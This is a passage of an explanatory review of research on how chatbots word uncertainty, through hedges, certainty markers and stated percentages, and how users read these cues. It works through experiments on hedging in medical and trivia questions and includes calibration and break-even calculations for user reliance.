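# How chatbots put uncertainty into words, and what users understand from it

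## What it means to express uncertainty and to be aware of it

A chatbot expresses uncertainty when the wording of its answer shows that the answer may be wrong. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of what the user types. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are true, and people have acted on false ones. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) mentions a lawyer who in 2023 filed a court brief containing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Many researchers have since called for chatbots to signal doubt in their answers. Psychologists already knew a fair amount about how people read phrases like "almost certain" in medicine, law and intelligence forecasting. But when Kim and colleagues ran their experiment in September 2023, few researchers had tested such phrases on chatbot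 users.

Suppose someone asks who built the first lighthouse on the Eddystone Rocks, off the south-west coast of England, and when. The same answer could come in any of these wordings:

- "Henry Winstanley completed it in 1698."
- "I'm not sure, but I think Henry Winstanley completed it in 1698."
- "It's not clear, but it seems Henry Winstanley completed it in 1698."
- "Henry Winstanley completed it in 1698 (85% confident)."

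The bare sentence is a plain answer. It gives the user no hint of how far to believe it, so they have to fall back on their past experience with chatbots, or on what they know about lighthouses. "I'm not sure, but" is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks an answer as uncertain. Being in the first person, it places the doubt in the system, and a better source might settle the matter. "It's not clear, but" is also a hedge, but a reader could reasonably take it to mean that historians disagree, in which case looking elsewhere won't help much. (A chatbot can also write "I'm sure it's", a certainty marker, which pushes the reader the other way.)

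Neither hedge includes a number, and readers don't infer a precise one. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to give lower and upper bounds for how confident a model seemed from its wording. The ten English speakers' bounds were about 23 percentage points apart on average.

A model generates "85% confident" as text, like the rest of its answer, and the number need not match anything inside the model. It still seems the most useful of the four expressions, because a user could in principle keep a tally and check it. But when Terranova and colleagues compared four ways of getting confidence out of models on multiple-choice questions, the percentages that models wrote out matched their actual accuracy worst, and hedges matched it better.

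The user cannot tell from any of the four wordings whether the builder or the year is in doubt. This matters because uncertainty awareness, a user's recognition that a given answer may be wrong, includes recognizing how likely that is and which part is in doubt. A user who has merely noticed the words "not sure" is only partly aware of the uncertainty.

### From the model's confidence to the user's decision

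People who want chatbots to hedge are usually counting on a chain of effects:

model confidence → wording → uncertainty awareness → understanding of the system → trust → reliance

Model confidence is the probability that an answer is right, as researchers estimate it from the model itself, regardless of how the answer is worded. One method is to read out the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer relative to the other options. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for multiple-choice questions. Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the new answers contradict the first. Strictly speaking, this measures consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

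Wording is faithful when the certainty it expresses matches the model's confidence. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that this is a more attainable goal than never being wrong, because the wording only has to match the model's confidence, not the facts. Some errors will still go unmarked, because faithful wording expresses confidence in a wrong answer when the model is confident in it.

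Current models fall short even of faithfulness. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether each of 13 models uses phrases such as "possibly" consistently, even if it means something different by them than people do. If it did, users could learn what the model means. Liu and Cohan averaged each model's confidence over all the sentences in which it used a given phrase, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, when the new sentences came from the same set of questions, and between 0.12 and 0.29 when they came from a different set. A user who has learned how confident a model is when it says "possibly" on one subject therefore can't safely assume the same on another.

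Even when the wording faithfully reflects the model's uncertainty, users may skim past it or explain it away. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the system hedged to avoid liability or to appear more human. Readers who interpret a hedge this way learn nothing from it about the answer. Others take it seriously but interpret it loosely. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of people checking a model's answers to medical questions, participants often used the displayed uncertainty as a cue rather than as a calibrated indicator of the AI's reliability.

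Awareness of uncertainty concerns a single answer, whereas understanding the system means knowing when and why it fails. A user can doubt the date 1698 that a chatbot gives for a lighthouse without knowing whether the chatbot is weak on dates, lighthouses or the seventeenth century. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 19,000 examples of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and then judging where else it would succeed. Their judgements were consistent enough to predict, but did not always match how the models performed. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

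Researchers measure both perceived understanding, which users report, and tested understanding, which users demonstrate. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood what the system's answers were based on and, separately, when those answers might be wrong. The two ratings were only weakly related (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of agreement between the items of a scale, was 0.21, where anything above 0.8 counts as good), so participants who felt they understood the basis for the answers did not necessarily feel they understood when the answers might be wrong. To test understanding, *Why not both?* (2023) gave participants nine multiple-choice questions, some of which asked them to simulate the model's behaviour or detect its errors. There is good reason not to substitute ratings for tests. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied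 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online, and found that participants' sense of understanding an AI system shrank once the researchers examined that understanding.

People can trust a system without understanding it. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from a system that sometimes saw only greyscale versions of colour images. They found that adding explanations generally made the system seem more competent, regardless of how well it performed. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability, is much harder to produce than trust alone.

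Trust also differs from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) follows a 2004 definition of trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the act of going along with the system's answer. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Studies have often conflated trust and reliance. The paper cites one experiment that defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine and another that measured it with a questionnaire, so the two studied different things under the same name. Trust and reliance can also diverge in practice. A user with too much to do may follow a system they don't much trust, and one who is sure of their own knowledge may ignore a system they do trust. In an older experiment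 cited in the same paper, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

Even a user who knows that an answer is doubtful may not have a better one. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers were no more accurate.

The chain is in this order partly for convenience, since a user can reject a hedged answer immediately without learning anything about the system. Success at one link in an experiment is weak evidence about the next.

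### Calibration and discrimination

User confidence is the probability that a user gives to the system's answer being right. Its quality depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual share of right answers. For example, about 70% of the answers a user rates at 70% should be right. Discrimination is the user's ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

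The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUC, the "area under the curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

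Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers and hedges five of them. All five unhedged answers are right, and so is one of the hedged ones.

User A ignores the wording and gives every answer 90% confidence. All ten answers therefore fall into one bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so the ECE is 0.30. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes 24 pairs. Every pair is a tie and counts as half, so the AUC is 12/24, or 0.5.

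User B gives 90% to the unhedged answers and 30% to the hedged ones. Accuracy is 100% for the unhedged answers and 20% for the hedged ones, so confidence is off by 10 percentage points in both groups and the ECE is 0.10. The AUC compares each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 24 pairs. The five unhedged right answers have higher confidence than all four wrong ones, which accounts for 20 pairs. The hedged right answer ties with all four, and each tie counts as half, which adds 2. The AUC is therefore 22/24, or about 0.92.

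User B is slightly underconfident about the unhedged answers and slightly overconfident about the hedged ones. ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, because it ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

A user can also do well on one measure and badly on the other. A user who gives all ten answers 60% has an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5. Yona and colleagues use the same case to show that perfect calibration can be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Users of a chatbot that hedges every answer equally are in about the same position. If User B's ratings were all 30 percentage points lower, so that the unhedged answers got 60% and the hedged ones 0%, the ECE would rise to 0.30, as bad as User A's, but the AUC would stay at 0.92. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, AUC depends only on the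 ranking, so moving every confidence by the same amount doesn't change it.

Yona and colleagues found that the AUC of models' own confidence clusters between 0.70 and 0.85 in published work on realistic factual questions. They simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. Withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the errors to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct ones. This loss is a large part of the argument for hedging doubtful answers instead of withholding them.

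Steyvers and colleagues applied both measures to real users and found that the users did worse than the models on each. They calculated AUC for each person, but pooled the participants for ECE because they had too few ratings per person. Pooling can make a group look better calibrated than its members are, because one person's overconfidence may cancel another's underconfidence within the same bin.

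### How the experiments work, and what agreement leaves out

Many of the experiments borrow a set-up from research on advice-taking, in which the participant acts as judge and the system as adviser. Participants see a question and the system's answer, then give their own answer. The researchers randomly vary the wording of the system's answer while keeping its content the same, and compare how often participants' final answers agree with the system's under each wording. If participants agree less often when the answer begins with "I'm not sure, but" than when it is stated plainly, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the hedge caused it.

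That comparison is sound, but the agreement rate overstates reliance, because much of the agreement would have happened without the AI system. Kim and colleagues asked people yes-or-no medical questions. Those who saw the system's plain answers agreed with it 80.9% of the time, but those who never saw the system still gave the same answer as it did 58.4% of the time.

A bigger difficulty is that the rate of agreement doesn't show whether users are accepting the right answers. Suppose a chatbot answers ten yes-or-no questions, six of them correctly, and two users each agree with it eight times. One accepts all six right answers and two wrong ones, and ends up with eight correct answers. The other accepts four right answers and all four wrong ones, and ends up with four correct. Both agree 80% of the time, but the first accepts right answers 50 percentage points more often than wrong ones,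 and the second accepts them 33 points less often. So a hedge that lowers agreement may have made people more discerning, or it may just have made them less willing to accept any answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier result in which hedging lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of answers without improving their accuracy.

Researchers can address this second problem by splitting the results by whether the system was right. To address the first, they can ask participants for their own answer before showing them the system's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them collected this first answer. Researchers can then count how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who began right kept their answer despite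 incorrect advice. Both counts exclude people who agreed with the system from the start.

The drawback is that participants need a first answer to give. Kim and colleagues did not ask for one because they had picked questions they did not expect people to be able to answer without help. These are also the questions people are most likely to take to a chatbot.

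## "I'm not sure" against "It's not clear": an experiment with medical questions

One of Kim and colleagues' questions was whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved spironolactone, a drug for heart failure and high blood pressure, for treating acne. It has not, though doctors sometimes prescribe the drug for acne. On 31 July 2023 the researchers put the question to Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, a search engine that writes its answers with a language model, and it answered yes.

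Participants saw this wrong answer in one of three versions. The plain version began with "Yes". The other two replaced "Yes" with "I'm not sure, but it seems like" or "There is uncertainty, but it seems like" and kept the rest of the text the same, including the links to sources. The researchers compared these wordings partly because Oba and Berger had found in marketing research that a first-person hedge ("I feel like") persuades people better than an impersonal one ("It feels like"). Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether the choice also matters when the hedge is meant to make people more careful.

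### Eight questions and four groups

The researchers adapted eight yes-or-no questions from MedQuAD, a public collection of medical questions, and reworded some of them so that a web search would not show the answer straight away. The right answer was yes for four questions and no for the other four. Copilot had answered four of the eight correctly. Someone who always answered yes, or always agreed with the system, would therefore score 50%.

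The 404 participants were US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of these, 104 saw only plain AI answers, 92 saw some with first-person hedges, 94 saw some with impersonal hedges, and 114 saw no AI answers. In the two hedged groups, four of the eight answers, chosen at random, carried a hedge. Everyone could look things up wherever they liked.

Because of the random draw, the hedges did not indicate which answers were right. A participant who accepted every plain answer and rejected every hedged one would have scored 50% on average, no better than one who accepted everything. Hedges could still raise accuracy, but only by leading people to check a more reliable source than the system, such as a web search. Such sources were easy to find, since the group without AI got 74.2% of the questions right.

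Everyone who saw the system's answers had read at the start that the answers might be inaccurate even when they sounded convincing. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a hedge to a general disclaimer.

The researchers discarded 252 of the 656 completed responses, mostly because people failed an attention check. After that, the groups that saw hedges were the smallest and the group without AI was the largest. This could easily be chance, but participants who saw hedges also had more open-ended questions to answer, and off-topic answers could get a participant excluded. If the checks removed more careless people from the hedged groups, that would explain part of those groups' higher accuracy.

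### What the hedges changed

These are Kim and colleagues' estimates for each group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw only plain answers. The researchers did not report significance tests for the last two rows.

| | Plain answers only | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
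| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Confidence in the system's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | |
| Intention to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | |
| Answered correctly when the system was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
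| Answered correctly when the system was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system by about 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 9. (*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites this experiment as one in which hedging did not improve accuracy, but first-person hedges did improve it.) The gain came from questions that the system got wrong. On those questions, participants who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people without AI, who reported searching the web for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% for participants who saw only plain answers. The people without AI were also faster, taking 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13.

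Impersonal hedges moved agreement and accuracy in the same directions as first-person hedges, but by about half as much, and neither change was significant. When Kim and colleagues compared the hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was in intention to use the system. The experiment therefore doesn't show that "I'm not sure" affects agreement or accuracy more than "It's not clear" does, since one effect can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly.

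The order reverses when hedged answers are compared with plain ones within each group. Impersonal hedges significantly lowered agreement with the answer, from 84.7% to 70.9%. First-person hedges lowered it less, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and that drop was not significant. Both kinds significantly lowered people's confidence in the answer.

A possible explanation is that first-person hedges make users doubt the whole system, while impersonal hedges make them doubt only the answer. The results for plain answers fit this. When a plain answer was wrong, participants in the first-person group still got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group, which was almost the same as in the group that never saw a hedge. Intention to use the system also fell only in the first-person group. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the differences may be partly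 noise.

The gain in accuracy may have had little to do with where the hedges were. People in the first-person group got 75.7% of the questions right when the system's answer was hedged and 73.6% when it was plain, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. Participants did notice which answers were in doubt, since they rated their confidence in hedged answers at 3.44 and in plain ones at 3.88. But much of what helped the first-person group seems to have been a general wariness of the system.

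Participants' average confidence in their own final answers was between 4.2 and 4.4 in all four groups, where 4 means "fairly confident". It hardly differed between the groups, even though people who saw only plain answers were wrong more often.

Participants were less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person, and one found it "very non-committal". This was a sensible reaction and a step towards calibrated trust, because the system was wrong half the time. Participants rated its honesty about the same, at 3.85 with first-person hedges and 3.80 without. The largest drop was in their agreement that they could always rely on it to find information, from 3.46 to 2.97.

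A company may still count this as a loss. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on how well AI assistants remember users' preferences, describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which people played a word game with advice from GPT. They were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that had hedges or certainty markers added.

### Two problems with the wording

Kim and colleagues describe the three versions of each answer as identical except for the hedge. But the hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", which sometimes changed the answer's meaning. One question was whether deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, is a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella. The right answer is no. Copilot answered that yes, it is a serious side effect. Without the "Yes", the sentence means only that the side effect is serious, and a reader could accept that and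 still answer no. The researchers would have counted this reader as resisting a wrong answer.

Only one of the four wrong answers was affected this clearly, but that is a quarter of them, so some of the apparent benefit of hedging may come from the missing "Yes". The problem affects the comparison between hedged and plain answers more than the comparison between the two hedges, because both hedged groups saw the altered sentence.

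The two kinds of hedge differed both in grammatical person and in the words that followed. Impersonal hedges always continued with "it seems like", whereas some first-person hedges continued with "I would guess" or "I'd guess that", which sounds less certain. These weaker phrases appeared only in right answers. If they had any effect, they would have made people reject more right answers, so first-person hedges might have done slightly less harm if they had all continued with "it seems like".

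### What participants thought the hedges meant

At the end of the experiment, 90.2% of participants who saw first-person hedges and 88.3% of those who saw impersonal hedges said they had noticed that the system sometimes expressed uncertainty. The question quoted an example of the wording, which makes it easy to say yes, so the share who actually noticed may be lower.

Kim and colleagues then asked when and why the system expressed uncertainty, and sorted the written replies. Of the 186 people in the two groups, 102 thought it had trouble with the particular question, for instance because it had found no answer or conflicting ones. Ten thought the question was simply hard, and five took the hedge as encouragement to check the answer. Three assumed that the designers had programmed it in, and one of these three guessed that a message appears whenever a certainty score falls below a set level.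 A faithful system might work roughly that way, but in this experiment the hedges were assigned at random.

The wording shifted these interpretations as one would expect. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. In the impersonal group, 51.5% blamed conflicting or unreliable information or the difficulty of the question, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group. The researchers reported no significance tests for these differences, and the first author did the initial sorting of the replies.

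Most of the questions in the experiment had a settled answer, so the impersonal hedge could mislead people into thinking there was little point in looking elsewhere. For example, if someone asks whether the FDA has approved a drug, "There is uncertainty" wrongly suggests that the answer is disputed.

Neither wording made participants feel that they better understood when the system's answers might be wrong. They rated their understanding at 3.80 out of 5 without hedges and 3.68 with either kind. This is weak evidence about whether hedges can help people learn when a system fails, because these hedges were placed at random and even an attentive participant would have found no pattern in the eight answers.

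### When a randomly placed hedge helps

A hedge can make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones, so whether it helps depends on how often the system is right. Kim and colleagues did not calculate the accuracy above which a hedge stops helping, but their averages allow a rough estimate.

In the first-person group, when the system was right, participants answered correctly 92.9% of the time if its answer was plain and 89.2% if it carried a hedge. The hedge therefore cost 3.7 points. When the system was wrong, the figures were 43.6% and 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. If the system is right on a share *p* of the hedged answers, then

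change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × gain − *p* × cost

The change is zero when

*p* = gain / (gain + cost)

First-person hedges break even when the system is right about 69% of the time (8.4 / (8.4 + 3.7) ≈ 0.69). They help below that accuracy and do harm above it.

Impersonal hedges had larger effects in both directions. They lowered users' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% (11.7 points) when the system was right, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% (15.2 points) when the system was wrong. These effects would cancel out if the system were right about 57% of the time, or 15.2 / (15.2 + 11.7).

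With a system that is right half the time, as in the experiment, both hedges add about 2 correct answers per hundred hedged ones. With a system that is right 90% of the time, first-person hedges would lose about 2.5 correct answers per hundred and impersonal hedges about 9. Compared with people who saw plain answers, people without the system scored 10.6 points lower on the questions it got right and 31.7 points higher on those it got wrong. By the same formula, people would do better without the system than with its plain answers if it were right less than about 75% of the time.

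These thresholds are uncertain because they are based on averages from eight questions, and small changes in those averages move them. For instance, the paper's text gives 92.2% where its chart gives 92.9%, and using the lower number would raise the first-person threshold from 69% to 74%.

The choice of comparison matters even more. The calculation compares hedged with plain answers within the same group. Comparing the whole first-person group with the group that saw no hedges is more favourable to hedging, because the first-person group did slightly better even when the system was right (90.2% against 88.5%). By that comparison, hedging does no harm when the system is right, so there is no break-even point. The comparison also includes the effect of hedges on how people treat plain answers, which a company deciding whether to introduce hedging would want to count. But it compares different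 people, and it is hard to see why randomly placed hedges would make anyone better at accepting right answers.

The experiment also used old Copilot answers, from July 2023, and the researchers picked questions so that half the answers would be wrong. A system that answers nine out of ten such questions correctly is far above either threshold, and random hedging would probably harm its users.

Such a system can still benefit from hedging if it hedges selectively. The formula depends on how often the hedged answers are right, which can be much lower than the system's overall accuracy. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, and hedges 100. If it picks the 100 at random, about 95 of them will be right, and with first-person hedges its users will end up with about three fewer correct answers. If it picks 100 of which only 60 are right, they will end up with about one more. Even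 this small gain depends on people reacting to well-placed hedges as they did to random ones.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the placement of hedges made a large difference to which moves participants accepted. The 210 participants judged recorded games in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place but could not see the pieces it chose. When the AI's messages described the chosen piece without hedging, participants accepted 78.6% of right moves and 57.1% of wrong ones. The researchers then added hedges to the messages for about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance dropped to 36.4% for wrong moves, but only to 73.7% for right ones.

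No real system can place hedges this way, because that requires knowing which moves are wrong. For another group, the researchers therefore used the model's own uncertainty to place the hedges. On the moves in this study, that uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong, so the hedges were in effect random, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Participants accepted 50.2% of wrong moves and 60.1% of right ones. Compared with no hedging, acceptance fell by 6.9 percentage points for wrong moves and 18.5 for right ones, so hedging would break even if the AI were right on about 27% of moves. It was right on about 36%, so the hedges did more harm than good even though the AI was usually wrong.

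One likely reason for the difference is that people could look up a doubtful medical answer but not a doubtful puzzle move. The harm was also milder than it appears from the numbers, because participants who did not accept a move could ask the AI to explain or verify it. If the move was right, this would have taken extra time but not necessarily caused a mistake.

### Whether hedges make people check the sources

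If random hedges help only by sending people to better information, it matters whether people look for it. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, participants said they did their own web search for 23.0% of the questions with plain answers and 34.1% of those with hedged ones, a significant difference. With impersonal hedges, the increase was smaller, from 19.2% to 26.9%, and not significant.

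The researchers tracked clicks on the links supplied with the answers and found no significant increase when an answer included a hedge. Participants said they had based their answers on the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some apparently read only the link titles, and one assumed that an answer was right if the title agreed with it.

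Clicking was largely a personal habit. In the impersonal group, 50 of the 94 participants never opened a link and 17 opened at least one for every question. Only the other 27 clicked for some questions and not others, so a hedge on a particular answer could change few people's behaviour. Clicking also wouldn't always have helped, since one of the two sources for the answer about Ocella was a law firm's page about blood-clot lawsuits.

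A small pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, presented by Sohn, Hong and Park at a workshop in November 2025, found a much stronger effect on clicking. People opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. A chatbot had answered obscure trivia questions, and half its answers were wrong. Each answer had a "View Source" button, which led either to a page that supported the answer or to an unrelated one. After opening the source, people adopted 58% of the answers with a supporting page and 16% of those with an unrelated page.

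The pilot had only six participants, and the researchers reported no significance tests. The participants also had no other way to check an answer, because the rules forbade outside searches. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people in doubt could search the web, and many did. This difference may be why the hedge affected clicking so much more in the pilot.

Sohn and colleagues also concluded that the hedge made people more selective, because it reduced adoption more when the source was unrelated (from 60.0% to 50.0%) than when it supported the answer (from 63.3% to 56.7%). Each percentage is out of 60 answers, so the drops were six answers and four. A difference of two answers is too small to support the conclusion. The researchers also did not separate adoption of right answers from adoption of wrong ones, so the pilot can't show whether the hedge reduced overreliance.

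Records of ordinary chatbot use suggest a much smaller effect. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim and the user replied. They used a language model to sort the replies into checking (asking for a source or confirmation), challenging (disputing the answer) and accepting (simply carrying on). Users checked or challenged the claim in 28.7% of the exchanges.

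When an answer contained uncertain wording, users were 1.10 times as likely to check it, relative to accepting it, and 1.04 times as likely to challenge it. The comparison controls for topic, model and answer length, among other things. Both associations are small, and hedges may not have caused them. Chatbots may hedge more on hard questions, which users would be more inclined to check anyway. The records also contain no clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked something up without mentioning it counts as accepting the answer. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the user is only asking the system that made the claim.

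Some people check much more than others, as with the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, Biswas and Lin found that users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. The task also mattered. When people asked for technical help, they were slightly more likely to check an answer with uncertain wording but less likely to challenge it (0.86 times as likely). Perhaps a user whose code doesn't work has less to argue about when the chatbot has already said that its fix may fail.

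Sohn and colleagues used only "I'm not sure", and Biswas and Lin counted all uncertain wording together, so neither study compared first-person with impersonal hedges. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of hedge therefore comes mainly from Kim and colleagues, whose clearest finding about it is on willingness to use the system.

### What Microsoft recommends

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of guidance for people who build AI products, nevertheless presents first-person hedges as a way to convey that an answer may be wrong, and cites Kim and colleagues. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, and Kim did most of her work on the study as an intern there. One of the page's examples is "I am 60% confident that…", although the experiment did not test percentages.

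The page also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and says designers should test them with users of their own system. For example, the break-even calculation shows that a hedge that helped users of a system that was right half the time could hurt users of a more accurate one. Users could also come to treat every answer without a hedge as safe.

Kim and colleagues had also worried that "I'm not sure" might make a system seem more human and so lead people to trust it too much. They found no sign of this. Ratings of how human the system seemed were 3.07 out of 5 with plain answers and 3.00 with first-person hedges. They still caution that the first person may strengthen any message, so "I'm sure" could do more harm than an impersonal claim of certainty. They also advise regulators not to impose blanket requirements on how systems express uncertainty until there is more research.

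## What users infer from plain answers, and what they learn over many rounds

Kim and colleagues tested hedges but no certainty markers, and their participants each saw eight answers without finding out which were wrong. Someone who uses a chatbot every day sees mostly plain answers, and sometimes learns later that one of them was false. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied both situations in *Relying on the Unreliable*, using a trivia game they ran from September to November 2023.

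Players saw questions about capital cities, such as "What is the capital of Palau?", each with a reply from an AI agent called Marvin. They chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. The researchers used countries whose capitals few people know, so players had to judge his replies mostly by their wording.

### Plain answers pass for confident ones

In the first version of the game, 25 people judged 106 questions each. They saw only the opening of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's…", without the city, and they never learned whether Marvin was right. The openings came from phrases that versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude had produced when the researchers asked them to state their certainty.

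People relied on Marvin 89.4% of the time when the opening contained a certainty marker, 86.3% when it was plain and 9.5% when it contained a hedge. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people take the absence of a marker as a sign of certainty. If so, users take most of a chatbot's errors for confident statements, because only about 5% of the models' answers contained any marker when the prompt did not ask for one.

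Whether users rely on an answer or look it up doesn't measure how confident they are in it. Someone who thinks a plain answer is 60% likely to be right may rely on it as readily as someone who is 99% sure. Kim and colleagues' participants were well short of certain about the plain answers they saw. The game therefore shows that people accept plain answers about as often as confident ones, but not that they believe them as firmly. With 25 people, even the comparison of acceptance rates is approximate. If each person had judged a single plain answer, the margin of error around 86% would be about 14 percentage points either way. The gap between plain and hedged answers is still far too large to be due to chance.

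Players looked up about nine in ten hedged answers, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers they saw. The difference probably comes from how much effort checking took. Players saw no answer that might persuade them, and they could "look it up" by choosing an option, without doing a search. Kim and colleagues' participants saw a full medical answer with links, and checking it took real work.

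The game also allows a second, rough comparison of first-person and impersonal hedges. One of the 25 players (4%) relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", one on "It's not entirely clear, maybe it's" and two on "It is not clear, maybe it's". These figures show no sign of a difference, but all three phrases contain "maybe", which could hide one, since only 16% of players relied on "Maybe it's" by itself. Figures for single phrases are also noisy. The results list "I am not confident, maybe it's" twice, at 0% and 8%, and give 20% for the same phrase with "I'm" instead of "I am".

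Zhou and colleagues recommend that models hedge without being asked and answer plainly only when they are confident. But once users expect doubtful answers to carry a hedge, they may trust a wrong answer without one more than before. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports a hint of this effect. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, participants accepted 62% of the wrong moves it failed to hedge, compared with 56% when it never hedged. The difference was not significant, and Kim and colleagues' results point the other way, since people who saw first-person hedges became warier of plain answers too.

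### Fifty rounds with feedback

Zhou and colleagues then let new players see Marvin's full answers and gave them feedback after every round. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. If a player thinks an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from relying on it is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

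which is above zero whenever *p* is more than one half. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on him would finish on zero, as would one who looked everything up. The only way to get ahead was to use the wording (or to know the capitals). Players' pay did not depend on their score.

The researchers recruited 25 people for each of three versions, and each person played 50 rounds. In one version, certainty markers always went with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. In the overconfident version, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds came with certainty markers, as in "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" (the capital is Port Vila). In the underconfident version, five right answers in the first 20 rounds came with hedges. The last 30 rounds had no such mismatches in any version.

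The table shows the share of rounds in which players made the right choice. The figures in brackets are for an imaginary player who relies on every answer that has a certainty marker and looks up every answer that has a hedge.

| Marvin's wording | Rounds 1–20 | Rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Well placed throughout | 97% over all 50 rounds (100%) | |
| Five wrong answers marked as certain | 76% (75%) | 86% (100%) |
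| Five right answers hedged | 66% (75%) | 98% (100%) |

With well-placed wording, players relied on 94% of the answers marked as certain and 7% of the hedged ones in the early rounds. After about 20 rounds, these figures were 99% and close to 1%. Players therefore had little to learn from the feedback, because they already knew what "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure" are supposed to mean, and Marvin used them that way. The 97% also depends on a perfect match between wording and correctness, which no real chatbot offers.

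In the overconfident version, players relied on 81% of the answers with certainty markers in the first 20 rounds, although only 66% of those answers were right. They relied on the five wrong ones 73% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but Marvin's wording was at fault. Under the scoring rule, players gain on average by relying on any kind of answer that is right more than half the time, so a player who could not tell false certainty from true should have relied on all of these answers. Players scored 76%, about what they would have scored by following the wording exactly.

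In the last 30 rounds, unlike the earlier ones, following the wording would have given a perfect score. Players scored 86%, making about four mistakes, while players whose Marvin had been underconfident averaged fewer than one.

### What kind of damage lasted

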